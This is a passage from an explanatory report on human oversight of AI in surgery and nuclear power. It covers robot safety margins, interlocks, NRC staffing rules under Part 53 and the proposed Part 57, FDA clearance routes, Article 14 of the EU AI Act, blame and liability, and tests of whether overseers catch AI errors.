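|---|---|---|
| Outline drawn on the scan | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| Alignment of the scan with the patient | 1.5 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Tracking of the instrument | 0.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Movement of the tissue since the scan | 0 mm | 3 mm |
| Combined error | 1.9 mm | 3.5 mm |
| Margin of two standard deviations | 3.7 mm | 7.1 mm |

A safety margin of almost 4 millimetres may be workable when a robot mills a hip. In gallbladder removal, a 7-millimetre margin around the main bile duct could cover much of the small duct that the surgeon needs to cut. A narrower margin would make the operation possible but would give the main duct less protection. Better tracking would hardly help, because most of the error comes from tissue movement. The robot would need to update its map during the operation.

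The TruDi allegations concern this same weakness. If a system shows an instrument in the wrong place, a forbidden zone that relies on the same position will be wrong too, so a zone around the carotid artery would not have protected a patient from that error, whatever caused it.

AI can also produce the map. In July 2026 the FDA authorised Smith+Nephew's TESSA, a navigation system for keyhole joint surgery. Its AI builds a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy from scans and overlays it on the live video (Eydis, 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*). TESSA guides surgeons and is not a robot with forbidden zones. But if a robot took its zones from an AI-made model, the safety claim would depend on AI. The boundary might still be useful, since the AI that draws the map may fail in different cases from the AI that moves the arm, but it would no longer be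 the simple, testable layer that Bye has in mind.

A separate check could restore some independence. In sinus surgery, the surgeon can touch a visible landmark with the instrument and see whether the screen shows the instrument in the same place. A force limit stops the robotic arm when tissue resists too much. It doesn't use the map, but a sharp instrument can cut an artery with very little force. For the bile ducts, an X-ray during the operation gives a different view of the anatomy. None of these checks catches every error, and each takes some time or has to be read correctly.

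### Advice is hard to confine

An AI is easiest to confine when it sends commands to a machine, because engineers can put a limiter between the two. Most tools now in use advise a person instead. These tools have no authority of their own, but their advice can lead to anything the person is allowed to do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA thinks that generative AI's open-ended inputs and variable outputs can make it harder to confine a device to its intended use.

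A plant can guard against bad AI advice by limiting the crew's actions instead of the advice itself. Suppose an AI wrongly tells a crew that there is too much water in the reactor and recommends stopping the emergency pumps, the same mistake that operators made on their own at Three Mile Island. A conventional interlock could keep the pumps running while the coolant pressure was low, whether the mistake came from the AI or the crew. Engineers would have to choose the conditions carefully, because in some situations the crew should stop the pumps.

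In ordinary keyhole surgery, the surgeon holds the instruments directly, and no such interlock can prevent a wrong cut. If an overlay marks the main bile duct as safe to cut and the surgeon believes it, the only remaining protection is for the surgeon or someone else in the room to check the anatomy again.

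## What the rules require, and who answers when oversight fails

In the United States, professional custom requires surgeons to recheck the anatomy before following an AI overlay, and malpractice law can penalise a surgeon who skips the check. No federal regulation requires it. Nuclear rules are stricter about who must be present, since they set how many licensed people an existing plant needs on each shift. The European Union has made human oversight of AI a legal duty for some uses in both fields, but that duty does not apply yet.

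### Who must be in a US control room

The binding rules for existing US plants are in section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under paragraph (i), the plant's owner may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls, meaning the equipment that directly changes the reactor's power. Under paragraph (j), nobody may use other equipment that could affect the power without the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and paragraph (l) requires the owner to put senior operators in charge of the other operators. Paragraph (m) requires a plant with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on shift, with a senior operator in the control room the whole time.

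None of these paragraphs mentions AI. Paragraph (i) restricts which people may use the controls, and plants have long had conventional controllers that can move control rods automatically, so the paragraph doesn't seem to stop an owner from connecting an AI to the controls. Other rules on equipment and on changes to a licensed plant would make this very hard, though. The law requires a person to be present and in charge, but not to approve each of the machine's actions. This is closer to the weak version of the case for human command (someone can stop the machine) than to the strong one.

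The staffing numbers are also specific to one kind of plant. Before Three Mile Island, the rules required only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). The later requirements for larger crews came from studies of large water-cooled reactors, and the NRC now accepts that they could be too high or too low for other designs.

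*Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which Southwest Research Institute prepared for the NRC, looked for places where the agency's framework doesn't fit AI. One group of gaps involves "implied manual actions", tasks that the framework assumes a person will do. For example, a guide may call for staff to inspect a pump and judge its condition. If an AI makes that judgement from sensor data, the guide contains no standard an NRC reviewer could use to decide whether the AI is good enough. Another gap involves the control room, which needs clean air and radiation shielding because people work there. It is unclear how much of this a plant without a crew would need.

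Many of these gaps are in regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the rules but aren't binding. An owner can propose another way to comply, so a gap mostly creates uncertainty rather than a prohibition. The joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US regulators has even less legal force, since it is expressly neither a requirement nor guidance.

### What the new reactor rules allow

Companies that want to build new reactors can now choose a different set of rules, Part 53. The NRC published it on 30 March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), and it took effect on 29 April, according to slides from ANS. Part 53 sorts plants into two classes, defined in *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations.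 An *interaction-dependent* plant needs its operators to help limit an accident. For a *self-reliant* plant, the NRC has accepted that the design meets a set of criteria for doing without that help.

| Rules | Who may use the controls | How many people | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 50.54, for existing plants | Operators whom the NRC licenses individually | Fixed by regulation | In force |
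| Part 53, interaction-dependent plants | Operators whom the NRC licenses individually | The owner proposes a number and the NRC approves it | In force |
| Part 53, self-reliant plants | "Generally licensed" operators, whom the owner trains and examines | Enough to monitor the reactor continually | In force |
| Part 57, for microreactors | Adjusted to reduced operator roles | Could allow autonomous operation | Proposed |

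For a self-reliant plant, the NRC approves the training and examination programme, but the owner runs it. The owner reports the operators' names to the NRC once a year, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

At an interaction-dependent plant, the owner has to support the proposed crew size with human factors analyses. The NRC's guidance to its reviewers covers arrangements that would be unusual today, such as portable monitoring devices used away from the control room, or one control room for several sites. It also cites the NRC staff's earlier acceptance that plants of NuScale's design could do without a dedicated shift technical advisor. The staff accepted this partly because of a test of the proposed crew and partly because the design relies less on operators' actions and leaves ample time to call for help.

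eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* contains something close to Bye's argument that design assumptions will fail. Every plant under Part 53 must have engineering expertise available in case the crew encounters a situation that its procedures and training don't cover. But the engineer can be somewhere else. For an engineer off site, the NRC's guidance measures the response time as the time it takes to answer the request, not the time it takes to understand what is happening. Someone who has been doing other work all day may answer within a minute and still need a long briefing.

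Other parts of the rule preserve human control more firmly. Both classes of plant must let licensed operators start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. The plant must also show directly whether relief valves are open or closed, information the crew at Three Mile Island lacked.

Part 53 most clearly requires a human in the loop during emergencies. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would provide it. A senior operator or a generally licensed operator must approve the departure first, so an AI could recommend it but not authorise it.

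The same section also lets a machine refuse dangerous requests, a power that advocates of human command usually want a person to have. In *load following*, a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as a request from the electricity grid for more power. At least one of three things must be able to refuse a request that would endanger the plant: an operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with tighter limits than usual.

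Part 53 doesn't require the automated system to be conventional. It defines automation as "a device or system that accomplishes (partially or fully) a function or task", which could describe an AI as well as a controller with fixed rules. The paper that the NRC co-wrote in 2024 carefully distinguishes between them. The difference would presumably come up when the NRC reviewed the equipment.

The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, the microreactor rule described earlier, would go further by allowing autonomous operation. To be eligible, a reactor must be able to prevent or limit accidents without active systems or operator intervention, according to NRC slides. If the operators' actions aren't critical to safety, the owner could also propose its own fitness-for-duty programme, which covers matters such as alcohol and fatigue. Targeted inspections would replace full-time resident inspectors. This is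 logical if the reactor is as safe as its designers claim, but it also removes some of the people who might notice if the reactor is less safe than claimed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists 26 January 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

Existing plants may also get more freedom. According to Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), the NRC proposed rules in September 2026 that would, among many other changes, allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The final rule on these changes is planned for 31 March 2027.

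### How surgical AI reaches patients in the United States

In surgery, the FDA regulates the devices, states license the surgeons, and hospitals decide which procedures each surgeon may perform. No body regulating surgery has a role quite like that of the NRC, which both approves a nuclear plant's design and licenses its operators.

Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues describe three routes to the US market in their 2025 draft, *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*. *510(k) clearance* requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *De Novo* classification is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. *Premarket approval*, the most demanding route, is for high-risk devices and is rare for surgical AI. Proprio's AI guidance system for spine surgery and Moon Surgical's Maestro, a robotic system with AI-powered camera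 control, both went through 510(k).

The 510(k) route suits a company that adds AI to an existing product. For example, a company that sells a navigation system can compare it with a new version that recognises anatomy and argue that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. Laboratory tests and recorded images are often enough evidence, so most such devices reach hospitals without a trial on patients. TruDi was already on sale when its manufacturer added machine learning.

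This is partly defensible, because a trial large enough to detect a halving of major bile duct injuries would need more than 31,000 patients. Requiring one would keep nearly all gallbladder software off the market, including any that works. But the difficulty of running that trial doesn't justify skipping a smaller experiment on whether surgeons notice the software's mistakes, which needs only a few dozen surgeons and a set of images.

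AI also changes after clearance. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes planned changes, how the company will test them and what effects they might have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. This lets the company correct a known weakness quickly, but a surgeon may have learned to recognise the mistakes of a version the hospital no longer uses.

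Guzman and colleagues want stricter rules for surgical AI because it guides irreversible actions, with "no time to cross-check and correct incorrect recommendations". They propose three tiers of risk. The highest would cover AI that guides navigation around critical anatomy and would require randomised trials. The middle tier would cover other real-time guidance and semi-autonomous instruments "that require human oversight". But if the surgeon has no time to check a recommendation, human oversight can't be what makes a device only moderately risky.

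In one area, US law already treats human review as a reason to regulate less. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, on the condition that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so an overlay for gallbladder surgery is still a device. But the exclusion is a good example of what Green objects to, because it exempts software from device regulation on the basis of a review that clinicians may not do.

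The FDA has also lost many of its AI specialists since early 2025, according to the Reuters investigation into TruDi. The NRC has been losing senior staff too. Regulators in both fields are relying more on what companies tell them, just as AI products are becoming harder to assess.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should be in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the plant or hospital to take, or do both.

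The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | How this might work in practice |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | A warning that developers haven't tested an overlay on inflamed gallbladders would help. Noticing a plausible wrong answer is much harder. |
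| Remain aware of automation bias | A provider can explain the bias in training, but physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed wrong suggestions. |
| Interpret the output correctly | A confidence score helps only if the surgeon or operator knows how often a score of 90% turns out to be wrong. |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A crew can ignore a diagnosis. A surgeon can reject an overlay but can't reverse a cut. |
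| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A reactor usually has such a state. An operation often doesn't, and the surgeon may have under two seconds to press the button. |

A fifth paragraph covers only systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, and it requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement resembles peer checking, so the EU could have required something similar in a control room or an operating room, but it did not.

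A separate article requires the plant or hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This addresses the overseer who isn't allowed to intervene, but one with the training and authority to act can still fail to notice that something is wrong.

**Surgical robots.** AI in a medical device is high-risk under the Act if an independent body has to assess the device before sale, as is the case for surgical robots and most software that guides surgery. But the robot has to contain AI, which under the Act means a system that infers from its input how to generate its output. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition in full. A da Vinci that only copies the surgeon's hands would fall outside it, and a bone-milling robot that follows rules its engineers wrote probably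 would too, even though it cuts by itself. Whether Article 14 applies therefore depends on how the machine was made as well as on what it does to the patient.

**Nuclear plants.** The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply, though it doesn't name reactors. An AI that protects a reactor from overheating would probably qualify, while one that searches maintenance records probably wouldn't. An AI adviser in the control room is harder to classify. The Act also exempts some listed uses that only prepare or check a person's work, and a provider might claim this exemption by arguing that its diagnostic tool leaves the real assessment to the crew. As with the US exclusion for decision support, claiming that a person is in charge would then reduce the legal duty to show that the person is able to take charge.

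The EU planned to apply these requirements to uses such as electricity supply from August 2026, and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. Amendments in 2026 postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The date for surgery could become less important, because the European Commission has also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the medical-device rules. As of December 2026, no hospital or plant has to comply with Article 14, though it is a good guide to what European legislators want.

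### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, a person can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. This is usually whoever was nearest to the machine at the time. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone* in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

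One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where operators took much of the public blame. They did make serious errors, but the concept implies only that the nearest person's share of the blame is larger than their share of the control.

Surgery is a good test because surgeons readily accept responsibility. In a white paper for the surgical society SAGES, Hashimoto and colleagues cite interviews in which surgeons generally saw themselves as "captain of the ship" even when using AI. There is little case law on surgical AI so far, so what follows is mostly inference from ordinary malpractice law. Under that law, a doctor is negligent if their care falls below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague.

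Suppose a surgeon cuts the main bile duct because an overlay wrongly marked it as safe. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the surgeon can be negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised the mistake. The surgeon might reply that reasonable surgeons do miss such mistakes, citing the experiment in which surgeons accepted three in five wrong suggestions. This could be a fair defence, but courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool and have expected them to verify critical information independently. The law may therefore require more vigilance than most surgeons show.

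Suppose the overlay correctly marks the duct as dangerous, but the surgeon rejects the warning, convinced that this is the small duct of the gallbladder. The patient's lawyer could have a recording showing the warning seconds before the cut. It would be hard to convey in court that the same software had perhaps given twenty false warnings that month.

Rejecting an AI's suggestion to depart from usual practice may not protect a surgeon from blame. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which, when the patient did badly, the public blamed doctors who had rejected such a suggestion no less than those who had followed it. The survey did not study actual verdicts, but it may indicate how juries would decide, since jurors are members of the public.

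So a surgeon can be blamed either way, but that doesn't always make the surgeon a moral crumple zone. With an overlay, the surgeon holds the instrument and can usually stop to complete the critical view of safety. The surgeon therefore has much of the control, and so much of the responsibility. Elish's concept applies better to the surgeon who supervises a robot and has a second and a half before it reaches an artery. It would also apply if a navigation screen showed the wrong position for an instrument behind bone, where the surgeon couldn't otherwise see it.

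### The makers' side, and the hospital's

Developers and hospitals can be liable too. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a developer may be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn users about known limits. A hospital may be negligent if it uses AI that is unsuitable for its patients, neglects updates or keeps a system that is performing badly. They use the "Swiss cheese" model to show how an injury can happen when harm passes through holes in several layers of protection. The developer is responsible for two of the five layers, the hospital for two and the surgeon for only the last. The surgeon's layer is the easiest to see because an operating report names the surgeon but not the engineer who chose the training images.

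Manufacturers also have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. They don't examine the patient, choose the operation or decide when to look away from the screen. In most US states, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, on the theory that the doctor is best placed to apply the warning to a particular patient. Ren and colleagues support the manufacturers' case with their finding that unexpected use was the most common problem among recalled AI devices. If manufacturers had to pay for every wrong output, they might withdraw software that prevents more injuries than it causes.

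This case is strongest when the warning is specific. A surgeon who reads "Not tested on acutely inflamed gallbladders" knows when to distrust the software. "The surgeon must verify all outputs" applies to every output, so it doesn't help the surgeon find the wrong one, though it may help the manufacturer in court. Manufacturers may also use contracts to disclaim liability or have the hospital agree to cover their losses, as Hashimoto and colleagues note. A hospital that signs such a contract could end up paying for a flaw in software it had no means of examining.

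The US Supreme Court has shielded devices with premarket approval from many claims that patients bring under state law, but gives much less protection to devices that reach the market through the easier 510(k) route. In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software, including AI, in products sold from 9 December 2026. They can make it easier for an injured person to prove a defect when the technology is very complex.

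Under the Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, US reactor owners pay for insurance that covers harm to the public, even if a supplier or anyone else caused it. Operators could lose their licences and reputations after an accident, but the public's compensation wouldn't depend on proving that an operator was at fault. This benefits people near the plant, but it could also mean that the supplier of a faulty AI has less to fear from a lawsuit than the maker of a surgical overlay.

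Hashimoto and colleagues propose that surgeons obtain a certificate for each AI tool, based on training in how that tool fails, and tell patients whether they have one. This is better than general training on AI. But a certificate could also make surgeons more of a crumple zone for blame, because a certified surgeon who misses an error will find it harder to argue that nobody could have caught it. Holding surgeons to that standard would be fair only if they had to catch such errors in a test to earn the certificate.

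### Does anyone have to prove that the overseer catches errors?

No rule in either field seems to require this for AI. The NRC's operator licensing rules come closest. Applicants must pass an operating test that covers a sample of 13 kinds of task, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. The 13 include recognising alarms and taking the right action in an emergency. Licensed operators take further operating tests every year. Examiners can simulate a broken pump or a faulty gauge, so the test measures whether people detect faults in the plant, but it doesn't require them to detect a wrong diagnosis from an AI adviser when it is fluent and well argued.

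Surgery has no equivalent legal test. Nonbinding FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers of some devices watch typical users perform critical tasks to find out whether the design leads them to make dangerous errors. A manufacturer could follow this guidance using only correct AI outputs, but the mammogram experiment showed that such a test can't identify who would catch a wrong one.

The wording of Article 14 comes close, since it requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. A regulator or court could read this as a demand for evidence. But the detailed duties concern what the system enables the overseer to do, and the Act's accuracy requirements apply to the AI, not to the AI and person together.

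A test of the overseer wouldn't have to be very large. If a plant's crews faced 59 planted AI errors on a simulator and caught every one, the owner could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of errors of that kind (assuming the trials are independent). The NRC may not need a new rule to ask for such a test, because Part 53 already requires human factors analyses to support a staffing plan. If the plan relies on operators to catch an AI's mistakes, a reviewer could reasonably ask how many they caught. A hospital could ask a surgeon the same question before allowing them to use an overlay on patients.
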